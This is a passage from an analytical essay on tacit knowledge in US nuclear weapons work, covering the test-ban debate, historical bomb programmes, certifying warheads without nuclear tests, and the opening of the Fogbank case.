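The warning about lost expertise is older than the 1995 article. According to *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, both sides of the test-ban debate had used it since the early 1950s. Supporters said a ban would slow the arms race by limiting what designers could do, while opponents said it would destroy the expertise the deterrent depended on.

This belief was also convenient for the laboratories, which were campaigning against a test ban. That campaign was one reason to be wary of what designers said, and MacKenzie and Spinardi added that some of it might also be the self-justification of an elite whose jobs were in danger.

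The laboratory staff who favoured a ban agreed that judgment mattered, but they rejected the conclusion that the laboratories had to keep testing. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, was the most persistent of them. In 1987, the year Livermore's managers told Congress how much they depended on testing, he wrote a report on maintaining the stockpile under a test ban. He concluded that the existing warheads were reliable, and robust enough for the plants to remake them without nuclear tests of the copies. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for more than twenty years, had taken a similar view in a 1978 letter to President Carter, which he signed with Norris Bradbury, a former director of the laboratory, and the physicist Richard Garwin.

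MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed both Kidder and Mark, so their sample was not limited to people who wanted to keep testing. Kidder and the managers disagreed about how much judgment the work would need. Kidder wanted the laboratories to keep well-tested designs unchanged. In a 1994 article with Tom Collina, he wrote that staff inspect the weapons regularly and replace deteriorated parts with ones that "do not differ significantly from the original". MacKenzie and Spinardi answered that somebody still has to decide which differences are significant.

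Both points have merit. Kidder's policy would reduce the dependence on judgment, because a designer has fewer questions to answer when copying a tested part closely than when changing it. It could not remove that dependence, because suppliers close and materials go out of production. Kidder's opponents could also fairly object that staff who only copy get little practice in deciding what they may change.

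After 1992 the laboratories' interests came into conflict. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* reports that stewardship brought them several billion dollars a year. Warnings about vanishing skills helped to justify that money, but the laboratories also had to certify the stockpile every year, which gave them a reason to say that their skills were sufficient. An outsider who discounts the laboratories' self-interested claims would therefore have to discount both the warnings and the reassurances. Attempts to make a weapon, or part of one, from somebody else's records are better evidence, because they can fail regardless of what the people involved want to believe.

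### What the argument means for disarmament

Christopher Ford used the difficulty of relearning to question one plan for disarmament. Some advocates of abolition, following Jonathan Schell's *The Abolition* (1984), had suggested that disarmed states could still deter one another by keeping the ability to rebuild their weapons in a crisis. People called this "weaponless deterrence" or "virtual nuclear arsenals", while Ford called it "countervailing reconstitution", a term he explained in a talk published by the Hudson Institute. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010), a paper for a conference on deterrence, examined whether the plan could work.

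He accepted Schell's point that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons from the world. But he added that this knowledge has many levels, and that people can find it very hard to relearn a skill after a long absence. A former nuclear power would probably want weapons that fitted its existing missiles, which is far harder than making just any bomb. Some experts he interviewed thought that a workforce with no experience of building or testing the current American designs might barely be able to rebuild them quickly and reliably.

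Those experts are anonymous, and their claim depends heavily on the words "quickly" and "reliably". A state that could accept a delay or a less dependable weapon would face an easier task. But weaponless deterrence requires both speed and reliability, because a threat to rebuild deters nobody if rebuilding might take many years or fail. Ford's objection to the plan he was discussing therefore holds even if relearning is slow rather than impossible.

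A commentator at Foreign Policy In Focus, a left-leaning American commentary site, quoted the same passage and wrote hopefully that if skills go rusty, the survival of nuclear knowledge may be less of a barrier to disarmament than people suppose. A Common Dreams opinion piece went further, arguing that nuclear weapons do not need to be disinvented because people gave up penny-farthing bicycles and steam cars without "disinventing" them. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks lasting knowledge makes disarmament impossible, but it does not address the fear that a rival might rebuild nuclear weapons in secret.

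Stephanie Buffett, an officer in the US Air Force, drew the opposite lesson in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (2013). She warned that the United States might forget how to make nuclear weapons before it had agreed to give them up, and urged it to preserve the knowledge for deterrence. She also noted that the loss would matter less to people who see the weapons as a political tool and do not need every one to be reliable. Her claim that neither the Department of Energy nor the Department of Defense had recognised the problem was wrong, at least for the laboratories. Seven years earlier, *TRUTH is Generated HERE* had described senior managers at Los Alamos stressing the need to pass on skills.

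Nick Ritchie, a politics scholar at the University of York, makes the most developed use of the argument in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), where he asks what it would take to make disarmament hard to reverse. He accepts that a state determined to rebuild whatever the consequences could probably do so eventually, which rules out "total" irreversibility. States could aim instead for "adequate" irreversibility, by making a return to nuclear weapons slow, expensive and politically difficult. At one end of the range of options, a state dismantles its warheads and keeps everything else. Near the other end, it also restricts or closes its nuclear power industry, which would remove some of the surviving skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi worried about.

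Ritchie treats a weapons complex as a combination of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology but could resume fairly easily because the rest of the system is still there. In strong decline, the equipment and the people with the skills are gone, and the remaining parts no longer fit together. The loss of tacit knowledge is one thing that can turn weak decline into strong decline. This happens slowly, because hardly anything disappears completely at first.

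His main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, political leaders and senior officers lost interest in nuclear weapons. Nuclear careers in the armed forces became less attractive, and the Pentagon downgraded or abolished some posts responsible for nuclear policy. Critics called it "erosion by design" and feared that the country was disarming itself without having decided to. The government then reversed the process.

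The case supports Ritchie's claim that a weapons complex can begin to deteriorate through neglect. It provides much less evidence about whether the damage can become permanent, because the government acted while the decline was still mild and had the money to reverse it. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has ever disarmed. South Africa, which built a small arsenal and gave it up, is the closest precedent, but it has not tried to rebuild, so nobody knows how hard that would be.

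Ritchie and Ford also point to a choice that a disarmed state would face. It could keep a team of specialists in practice in case another country cheated. That would make its threat to rebuild more believable, but it would preserve the skills whose loss was supposed to make disarmament last. If it let the team go, disarmament would be harder to reverse, but the state would have to trust that its rivals had done the same, and inspectors would find a few dozen experienced people much harder to count than missiles.

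## What attempts to copy the bomb showed

Designers may exaggerate how much their work depends on judgment, but whether a copied bomb explodes can be checked without relying on their accounts. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked at how other laboratories acquired nuclear weapons after 1945. A team with a good description and enough nuclear material should quickly build a bomb very like the original if documents contain most of what builders need. If much of the knowledge is tacit, the team will have to repeat a lot of the original work, and its bomb may differ from the original.

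The American wartime project took about three years, from 1942 to 1945. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, the later national programmes all took longer, regardless of what they started with.

| Programme | Work began | First successful test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
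| Livermore | 1952 | 1955 | All the Los Alamos papers, but strained personal contact |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training, but little help with weapon design |
| Iraq | Mid-1970s | None by 1991 | Published literature and imported equipment |

### The Soviet copy, made from papers

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the United States first tested in July 1945. Nobody who had worked on the American project worked on the Soviet one, so the Soviet bomb is the closest known case of a copy made from documents alone.

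Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet design laboratory, and a few trusted colleagues received the papers in 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided it was safer to copy one that had worked. Khariton asked for 70 people, and an official asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. In 1948 the laboratory brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy, because the scientists knew too little about production. The copy exploded on 29 August 1949.

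Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, quotes Khariton as saying that the stolen plans brought the test forward by "two or three years". Khariton also said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations. Both statements can be true if the plans mainly saved the team from choosing a wrong approach. Khariton is unlikely to have exaggerated how much time the plans saved, because he resented former intelligence officers who claimed credit for his scientists' work. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected the idea that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reported that a senior Russian intelligence official, whose service would have gained from the opposite view, agreed that nobody could just look at an atomic bomb and copy it.

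The work was repeated because of distrust and secrecy as well as tacit knowledge. Khariton's team redid the calculations partly to make sure that the papers were not disinformation. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell most of his colleagues that the papers existed. According to the historian David Holloway, quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov instead suggested promising ideas at meetings and seminars, and the physicists then investigated them independently. A team that trusted the documents and could share them might have finished sooner.

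Finding uranium also took up much of the four years. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the nuclear plants combined. Kurchatov had aimed for 1947, but there were setbacks, including a year in which the first production reactor had to close. The date of the test is therefore better evidence of how fast the country built an industry than of how fast its designers learned.

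Two years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which Khariton described as much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. By then, his team clearly understood more than Fuchs's papers contained.

### The British copy, made from memory

Britain had people who had helped make the original bomb, including William Penney, who later led the British bomb project (Historic England, 2022). An American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British had to leave their written records at Los Alamos, so they wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and he had kept some of the papers.

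The former Los Alamos staff could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. They knew much less about how to make them, because there were parts of the job that none of the staff had worked on. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, in November 1944, allowed for fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of whom worked on weapons alone.

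Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, five years after starting. The team had wanted to make "an object known to be successful", but built a variant instead. Penney changed the design in 1950, after the British decided that a bomber could not safely take off with a complete weapon on board, and the team changed it again the next year.

Britain took about a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, despite having more experienced people, which suggests that such experience was not what a copier most needed. Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Britain had less money for producing nuclear material, and other parts of the British government obstructed the release of skilled staff. The British also had to repeat experiments because they had left the records of the numerical results behind, so part of their delay came from a loss of explicit knowledge.

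France also took about five years, although the French scientists who joined the wartime project had not worked on weapon design. The dates therefore cannot show how much time a document or an experienced colleague saves.

Dennis compares the Soviet and British programmes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in an American intelligence journal. Both programmes relied on Fuchs, but the British had him in person and the Soviets had only his documents. Both ran into trouble and rebuilt much of what the Americans had already built. Dennis concludes that tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew".

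### Livermore's failures

Livermore could draw on the American stock of nuclear material, so a shortage of material cannot explain its early difficulties. It opened in September 1952 with a core of about forty people from Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists with recent doctorates. Few had any experience designing weapons. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, and Los Alamos gave some technical help. But Los Alamos staff resented criticism from Edward Teller, Livermore's co-founder, and the two laboratories sometimes found it hard to work together in person.

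Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both released far less energy than planned. After the first, more than half of the tower supporting the device was still standing. A third test, in April 1954, produced roughly a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore's first successful test was in March 1955.

Dennis takes the first two failures as evidence that well-trained people with full access to the files can still lack the tacit knowledge to make a working weapon, but Livermore was not trying to copy Los Alamos. Livermore's *Fifty Years of Innovation through Nuclear Weapon Design* (2002) describes the first device as deliberately unusual and presents failure as an accepted risk of trying bold ideas. Another Livermore history describes both tests as part of a commitment to be a "new ideas" laboratory. Livermore wrote these accounts long after it had become successful, but MacKenzie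 and Spinardi also say that it chose not to copy.

Herbert York, Livermore's first director, gave a blunter explanation to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. He said the early devices failed because they used "bad ideas" that Teller had brought with him. The next designs, which came mainly from Livermore's own younger staff with York's help, worked. York was praising designs he had contributed to, but the timing of the first success fits his account.

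Bad ideas and inexperience may both have contributed to Livermore's failures. York recalled that nobody in his group thought much of the third design, "but we went ahead and did it". A more experienced group might have refused, though Teller's standing may have mattered more than anyone's skill. Access to the files did not protect the new team from poor choices, but it might still have succeeded if it had tried to copy a proven design.

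### Buying the equipment

The cases from the 1940s and 1950s may exaggerate the problem for later countries. By the 1980s, a government could buy computers, software and precision equipment that earlier programmes had to make or do without. MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq to test whether such purchases could replace experienced people, because international inspectors examined its programme in great detail after the 1991 Gulf War.

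Iraq had plenty of money, a relatively large technical workforce and a thorough collection of the published literature. It had also bought much of what it needed from Western companies. Yet after about fifteen years it had no bomb and no final design. Its designers had produced at least five versions, which David Dorn, an American weapons designer, called "all primitive", though each improved on the one before. One inspector said he would not want to be nearby if the design under consideration fell off a desk. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an assessment that the programme's great weakness was a lack of skilled staff.

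Inexperience was only one of Iraq's problems. In 1981 an Israeli air raid disabled the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium, and Iraq then had to rely on separating uranium, which was more demanding. It never separated enough for a bomb, so even excellent designers could not have built one. The war also stopped the programme before it could succeed or fail, and experts disagreed about how close it had come. Iraq's experience is good evidence that imported equipment does not remove the need for skill, but we can infer little from it about how long the missing skill would have taken to acquire.

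Dennis adds that foreign intelligence agencies misjudged how skilled the Iraqis were. The agencies expected Iraq to start from the point other states had reached, but it went back to a method from the American wartime project. Someone counting Iraq's purchases could easily have overestimated what its staff could do with them.

Pakistan may be a clearer case. American officials said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, and Dennis cites press reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan still needed several years to make the design work. If these reports are right, the delay can't be explained by Pakistan lacking a design or having no enriched uranium. But the evidence comes from officials and journalists, and nobody has examined Pakistan's programme the way inspectors examined Iraq's.

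### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, which seemed to suggest the opposite. It was named for the unknown country that might next acquire the bomb. The laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recent doctorates and no training in weapons work.

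The experiment's managers took care to keep unwritten knowledge from reaching the physicists. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that the physicists communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". They could ask Livermore's specialists for calculations and experiments, but the specialists answered only the question asked. James Frank, the weapons designer who supervised the project, compared the committee to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

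The physicists finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of which went into writing it up. Livermore declared the experiment a success. After their last briefing, Frank told Dobson and Selden that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

*How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, published by Nautilus (2026), draws the usual conclusion that countries are held back by a lack of nuclear material rather than a lack of know-how. The experiment could not have shown this, because Livermore had excluded material production, engineering and fabrication from it. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the laboratories, workshops and factories it needed. In other programmes, most of the unexpected trouble came from the kind of practical work that the experiment left out.

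The physicists also had help beyond published information. Livermore's experienced staff ran the calculations and experiments for them, so they did not need to know how to do this themselves. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that Frank ranked them in the top quarter of American physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded.

Whether the design would have worked is less certain than Livermore's statement implies. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, noted that two of the laboratory's own reviewers, using codes the physicists did not have, got different results from theirs and thought the physicists were too confident in the predicted yield. Wellerstein saw no evidence that the design was a success. The report released since then contains Livermore's verdict that it was, but censors removed the technical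 grounds for it, and "the same order of magnitude" covers a wide range.

The physicists themselves believed their design was "credible without a test". They had probably produced something that would explode, which showed that able newcomers could get a long way with a library and expert assistance, but they were less good at judging how much to trust their design.

### How far lost expertise can be rebuilt

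MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that, as far as they could establish, every foreign programme that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s succeeded at its first attempt. This is awkward for their argument, because several should have failed if tacit knowledge were nearly impossible to acquire without a teacher.

The successes are less surprising given how much work came before them. Nuclear material was so expensive that governments had good reason to spend heavily on preparing the first test, and the Soviet and British teams stayed fairly close to a proven design. Livermore tested a novel device six months after opening, with material that others had made. These differences explain much of the contrast, but they also show that teams can rebuild much tacit knowledge by experiment.

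Dennis therefore calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He expects an inexperienced programme to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. That seems right if the early failures include the trials and rejected parts that come before a nuclear test. But he had no access to classified material, and no one can quantify the delay from the historical cases.

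The staffing plans are better evidence than the dates. Khariton's request for 70 people fell as far short as the first plan for Los Alamos had. Los Alamos grew partly because it took on purifying plutonium. But neither plan covered the huge plants that made the nuclear material, so those plants don't explain the error. Khariton underestimated the practical work even though he had a description of a finished bomb. A laboratory estimating the work needed to recover a lost skill from its old documents could easily make the same mistake.

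Teams that had built one weapon seem to have learned the next step faster. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three did so faster than the Americans had. They knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which helped, but their staff were also used to solving such problems together.

An established laboratory, with its own files and weapons, would start with more than any of these programmes had. Given enough money and time, it could probably relearn most of what it had lost. But if it could not test, it would have to judge for itself whether it had relearned enough, whereas the Soviet, British and French teams each found out by exploding a bomb.

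## Judging weapons without having tested one

Without nuclear tests, good and bad judgments about a warhead look the same, because the warhead stays in storage either way. Confidence can grow while judgment gets worse, because the simulation codes become more detailed every year and the colleagues most likely to doubt them retire. The best available evidence of how far confidence can depart from the facts comes from an earlier pause, when American laboratories stopped testing, kept approving weapons, and then tested again.

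### The pause of 1958 to 1961

The United States exploded 13 nuclear devices in seven days at the end of October 1958 and then stopped testing under a moratorium, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a 1989 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. President Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the country was no longer bound by the moratorium, but it did not test again until September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed.

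The laboratories kept working during the pause, and seven new warhead designs entered the stockpile, according to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987). In that report, which argued against a test ban, Livermore's managers also say that the laboratories had begun to lose a significant number of skilled people by the end of the three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi's older interviewees remembered that those who stayed came to trust their calculations more.

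The W52 was a warhead for an Army missile. In 1959 two accidental explosions killed six people at Los Alamos and showed that a material in the W52 was too dangerous to handle. Designers replaced it with a safer one, relying on calculations and on experiments that produced no nuclear explosion. They were so sure of the new version that they did not test it right away even when testing resumed, and it entered service in April 1962. When they later tested it, it released only a fraction of the expected energy, too little for military use. They redesigned it and tested it successfully within three months.

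Ageing caused a wider problem. Designers could predict fairly easily how fast a component would change with age, but they misjudged how the change would affect the weapon. After the pause, two tests of warheads in an aged condition, one type from each laboratory, each gave half the expected yield. The same weakness affected seven types in all, six from Los Alamos and one from Livermore. Miller and colleagues say that if the pause had continued, the laboratories might have kept some weapons in service beyond their useful lives.

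The designers were overconfident about questions that were new to them, and nothing corrected them for three years. The dates do not fit a loss of skill. Los Alamos began redesigning the W52 only about a year after testing stopped, so its designers had recent experience. They also had little experience of old weapons to lose, because the types retired by 1958 had lasted less than four and a half years on average.

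Miller and colleagues chose their cases to show that the country had to keep testing, but some of their evidence supports the opposite conclusion. They concede that the laboratories solved this ageing problem long ago and that another fault shared by so many weapons is now much less likely. One of the worst failures was also discovered without a nuclear test. Because designers could not test during the pause, they gave the W47, a submarine missile warhead, a mechanical safety device instead of a safer basic design. They were fully confident in the device, but it corroded, and an examination of sample warheads showed that a large share would have been duds.

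The nuclear tests that ended in 1992 could reveal manufacturing errors, but they provided little information about how warheads age. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories tested one stockpile weapon a year, and all but two of these were newly produced, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

Experienced designers were still being surprised long after 1961. The W80, a cruise missile warhead, was ready for deployment when Los Alamos tested it at the lowest temperature it might be exposed to in service. It had passed earlier nuclear tests and extensive non-nuclear ones, including some in the cold, but this time its first stage produced only a small fraction of the expected yield. In 1987, nobody could yet reproduce the failure from basic physics. Miller and colleagues ask how people who have never tested a weapon could do better than those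 who made these mistakes.

Designers who have never tested a weapon may well do worse. But the same cases show that experience did not make designers' predictions reliable, and that tests caught the errors. Experience does seem to have taught designers which questions they could not settle without a test. By 1987, according to the same report, no experienced designer would have made a change like the one in the W52 without a nuclear test, even though the codes had improved greatly. A designer who has never been badly wrong may find it harder to recognise such a question.

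### Tests as a check on people

A warhead type usually had fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, too few to measure its reliability statistically. Suppose a type passed ten identical tests. If each warhead works with probability *p*, the chance of ten successes is *p*¹⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.74. Ten successes would therefore not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a design that fails one time in four. The real tests also differed from one another, because designers used most of them to try something new.

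*TRUTH is Generated HERE* concludes that military planners trusted the warheads because they trusted the designers, who had a long record of producing devices that worked. Air Force Magazine (2000) called the tests a "crucial audition period" for designers. When testing stopped, the laboratories therefore lost a check on both the condition of their warheads and the judgment of their staff. They have found much better substitutes for checking the warheads than for checking the staff's judgment.

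The loss mainly affected Los Alamos and Livermore. Sandia can test most of its non-nuclear parts above ground and had moved away from relying on underground explosions before 1992, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015).

### Old tests and new experiments

A laboratory can ask a designer to predict the result of a test that others carried out decades ago. The designer models the old device with a current code and compares the answer with the archived measurements. A clear mismatch means there is a fault in the code, the data or the way the designer used them.

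A match between the code and an old test result is harder to interpret, because the people who wrote the code have usually seen the old results and may have adjusted the code to fit them. A supervisor can hide the result from a newcomer, but this works only once per person for each test. The measurements also need interpreting. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, an anthropologist describes an afternoon spent watching a retired scientist annotate data from a 1980s test. The scientist explained that many things could affect the quality of the data and that someone without test experience might not know to allow for them.

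New experiments avoid part of this problem, because nobody knows the answer in advance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the main kinds in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026). In hydrodynamic experiments, scientists put a substitute material that cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction under so much pressure and shock that it begins to flow like a liquid. In subcritical experiments, they compress plutonium itself but stop short of a self-sustaining reaction.

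These experiments come closest to the old routine of committing to a prediction and finding out whether it was right. A supervisor can learn from them whether a young designer predicts well and notices when a result doesn't make sense. But the experiments cover only what happens before a nuclear explosion would begin. The W80 had passed experiments of this kind before it failed in the cold.

Fusion experiments reach some of the extreme temperatures and pressures of an explosion, on a tiny scale. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore does this with lasers, and the Z machine at Sandia with huge pulses of electricity. Livermore had hoped to achieve ignition, meaning that a fusion experiment releases more energy than the lasers deliver, by 2012, and its simulations suggested that it could. It did not succeed until December 2022, when it became the first in the world to do so. Staff who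 worked through those ten years saw experiments prove a trusted code wrong. It is less clear how far that experience helps them judge a flaw in an old warhead, which is a different problem with different materials.

The machines are getting old too. GAO reports that the Livermore facility is nearly 20 years old and the Z machine nearly 30, and that both need new parts to reduce the risk of a catastrophic failure. NNSA expects the work to cost about $302 million at Livermore and $118 million for the Z machine through roughly 2031. Three projects to improve subcritical experiments in Nevada will cost roughly $3.3 billion and should finish between 2030 and 2033.

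These projects are part of a 20-year plan that NNSA completed internally in 2024, which lists 46 investments in scientific facilities, 35 of them new buildings or machines. The plan was also supposed to cover the scientists and engineers who would use them. When NNSA asked its contractors how much extra money they would need for staff, they said $1.2 billion a year, more than NNSA had expected to spend on additional staff, equipment and facilities combined.

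NNSA considered the figures unreliable, left them out and made no plans to return to them. It had reason to distrust them, since the laboratories had interpreted the question differently and contractors have an interest in larger budgets. But GAO found that, as a result, NNSA does not know what its scientific workforce will need. GAO recommended a proper analysis, and NNSA has now described steps to carry it out. NNSA has ranked the machines that could prove designers' predictions wrong, but it does not yet have a dependable estimate of the cost of the people who would make those predictions.

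### Review by the rival laboratory

Congress and the laboratories have long treated competition between Los Alamos and Livermore as a protection against error. The government set up Livermore partly to reduce the risk of relying on a single group of designers with shared blind spots. Yet the National Academies found that before 1992 the two laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, and mostly after a test had failed. They had less need for such reviews when a nuclear test would show who was right. In one famous exception, Los Alamos showed that an X-ray laser Livermore had proposed, powered by a nuclear bomb, would not work.

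Of all the substitutes for nuclear testing, review by rivals gives the most direct view of a designer's competence. A rival can ask why a colleague chose one approximation over another, repeat the calculation with a different code, and see how the colleague responds to an awkward question. Reviewers can also find a mistake in the reasoning when the conclusion is right, which a nuclear test could not do.

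Reviewers can't find a mistake they would have made themselves. In the 1960s, both laboratories had weapons with the same unsuspected ageing problem, although they prided themselves on thinking differently. Today they draw on the same archive of tests, and reviewers with test experience are retiring along with the people they review. Agreement between the laboratories is good evidence against a careless error but much weaker evidence against a mistaken assumption they share.

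The Academies' committee identified six strengths of design work in the testing years: testing itself, capable staff, two laboratories with overlapping expertise, thorough internal reviews, vigorous design competitions and a strong sense of threat. It judged that all except testing were still largely available. It especially favored competitions because they took people through every step from an idea to a tested prototype. The laboratories held more than fifty of them during the Cold War. A competition without a nuclear test can exercise most of the same skills, but the judges have to choose the winner by opinion.

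The National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) rated the laboratories' systems engineering, the work of making all the parts function together, as very high. It also warned that, without tests of the full system, opportunities to use the necessary skills were decreasing and often did not exist. The rating rests largely on discussions with staff, which can show whether people are able, well trained and keen, but not how often they would be right about a nuclear explosion.

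The same committee described a case where the laboratories could have looked for contrary evidence and did not. Los Alamos and Livermore had jointly studied how plutonium parts age, and in 2007 the work led to an estimate that the parts would last at least 85 years. The laboratories then dropped further planned studies, including some on other plutonium alloys, and left several questions open. Later work at Livermore supported the estimate for the main alloy, so the conclusion was probably sound. But the reassuring estimate had removed the motive to keep checking. A test ban also reduces checking, but no treaty or law prevented these studies.

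### Margins and uncertainties

Since about 2000 the laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to estimate how much they do not know. Staff choose a quantity that must be high enough for a warhead to work, then estimate its expected value and the lowest value that would be enough. The margin, M, is the difference between the two, and the uncertainty, U, is how far off that difference could be because of errors in either estimate. If M/U is well above 1, the warhead should work even if the estimates are somewhat off, but a ratio close to 1 or below it is a problem because errors could use up most or all of the margin.

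Take an imaginary device that must produce at least 100 units of some output, and that its designers expect to produce 130. The margin is 30. From measurements, the designers think the minimum could be wrong by 6 units. From the past record of their code, they think the prediction could be wrong by 8. If the two errors have nothing to do with each other, the designers can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

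- U = √(6² + 8²) = 10
- M/U = 30/10 = 3

A colleague then points out that the device contains a new material, on which the code has no track record, and estimates that the prediction could be off by 24 units. This raises U to √(6² + 24²), or about 24.7, and the ratio, which had looked comfortable, falls to 1.2. She also suspects that a single fault in the code affects both estimates. If so, the errors could add directly, making U 30 and the ratio exactly 1.

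The ratio fell from 3 to 1, with no change to the device and no new measurements, because two people disagreed about how far to trust a code outside the conditions it had been checked against and whether two errors were related. Designers used to settle these questions by what they called judgment.

The calculation also leaves out effects nobody has thought of. If the imaginary device lost half its output through ageing, as two real weapons did in the 1960s, it would produce 65 units instead of 130, far below the minimum. Even the sceptical colleague's allowance of 30 would not have covered the drop.

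The method helps by putting judgments on paper. A reviewer can challenge an error of 8 units much more easily than a senior designer's feeling that a change is probably fine. A 2004 Livermore publication, quoted in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, called the method a "better way of certifying the nuclear stockpile" than testing, because it makes staff look for gaps in their understanding. That overstates the benefit, since people can look for gaps and still miss one.

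It could also help a laboratory check its designers over time. If they regularly say their predictions are good to within 8 units, and experiments keep producing results 15 units away, they are overconfident, and a manager can show them the record. This works only for quantities the laboratory can measure without a nuclear explosion, but it would at least reveal a general habit of overconfidence.

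Another option is to increase the margin, M, so that disagreements about the uncertainty, U, matter less. The laboratories planned to do this with the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new weapon Congress was considering in 2006. Designers have much less freedom to increase M in an existing warhead.

### Who certifies the experts

Every year, the laboratories review each type of warhead and advise whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. The review brings together surveillance findings, experiments and calculations. Senior people must sign the conclusion, but the review provides no new evidence about whether their judgment is good.

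Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who began fieldwork at Los Alamos in 1997, interviewed a senior weapons designer there whom she calls Robert in *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002). He pointed out that lawyers have the bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers never set up anything similar because nuclear tests served that purpose. He complained that the annual review, which had replaced the tests, was "a paper exercise" that did not settle who would certify the experts or, later, their replacements. The same interview appears in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, which is almost certainly also by McNamara, so the two texts should not count as independent evidence.

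In May 1993 the laboratories' directors went to Washington to argue that they needed more tests to be sure of the stockpile, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. They did not get the tests, and the moratorium has since rested on a continuing official assessment that the country does not need to test. The laboratories' own position has changed, perhaps because the substitutes for testing turned out better than the directors expected, or perhaps because people got used to working without tests, as they did after 1958. The annual review cannot show which explanation is right, because it would probably read much the same in either case.

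The work also changed from designing weapons to assessing them. One Los Alamos scientist told McNamara, "We're not designers anymore," and said that some colleagues disliked being "assessors" instead. Assessing gives people less chance to discover their own limits than designing and testing a device, which shows them whether it works. Someone who decides that a defect is harmless may never find out whether they were right.

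Hugh Gusterson found several people at Livermore who considered stewardship boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". *TRUTH is Generated HERE* reports hardly any such boredom among the Los Alamos designers its author observed, young or old. The laboratories may have differed, or people may have complained more freely to Gusterson, an outsider. Enthusiasm helps the laboratories keep recruits, but a manager can learn little from it about their judgment.

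Most of the worry in these studies comes from older staff talking about younger ones. One exception is a young designer with a doctorate in high-energy physics, whom two respected senior colleagues had taken on. He did not claim to have mastered the work. "There's a lore to doing things," he said, and he was still learning it. Another designer from the same training course later spent time with the laboratory's statisticians to understand uncertainty better. Both seem to have known that a good physics degree was not enough, but two people are a very small sample.

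In their lectures, senior designers told newcomers about embarrassing failures as well as triumphs. These stories may be the closest young designers come to being proved wrong by a nuclear test in Nevada. Nobody has measured whether hearing about someone else's mistake makes a designer as cautious as making their own.

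## Fogbank: a material the United States had to learn to make again

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, but by 2000 almost everyone who knew how had left. Its composition, purpose and manufacturing process are secret. But officials have published a good deal about their trouble making it again, so it is the best documented case of the weapons complex losing an ability. The loss was also visible, because new batches of Fogbank failed their tests.

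### From the last old batch to the first new one

Y-12 stopped making Fogbank when no warhead in production needed it. *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, from the military news site TWZ, dates the closure to 1989, when the plant finished the last W76. NNSA dates the decision to the early 1990s, before anyone planned to rebuild the W76. Y-12 dismantled the production facilities and kept only a pilot plant, which could make small quantities for testing.

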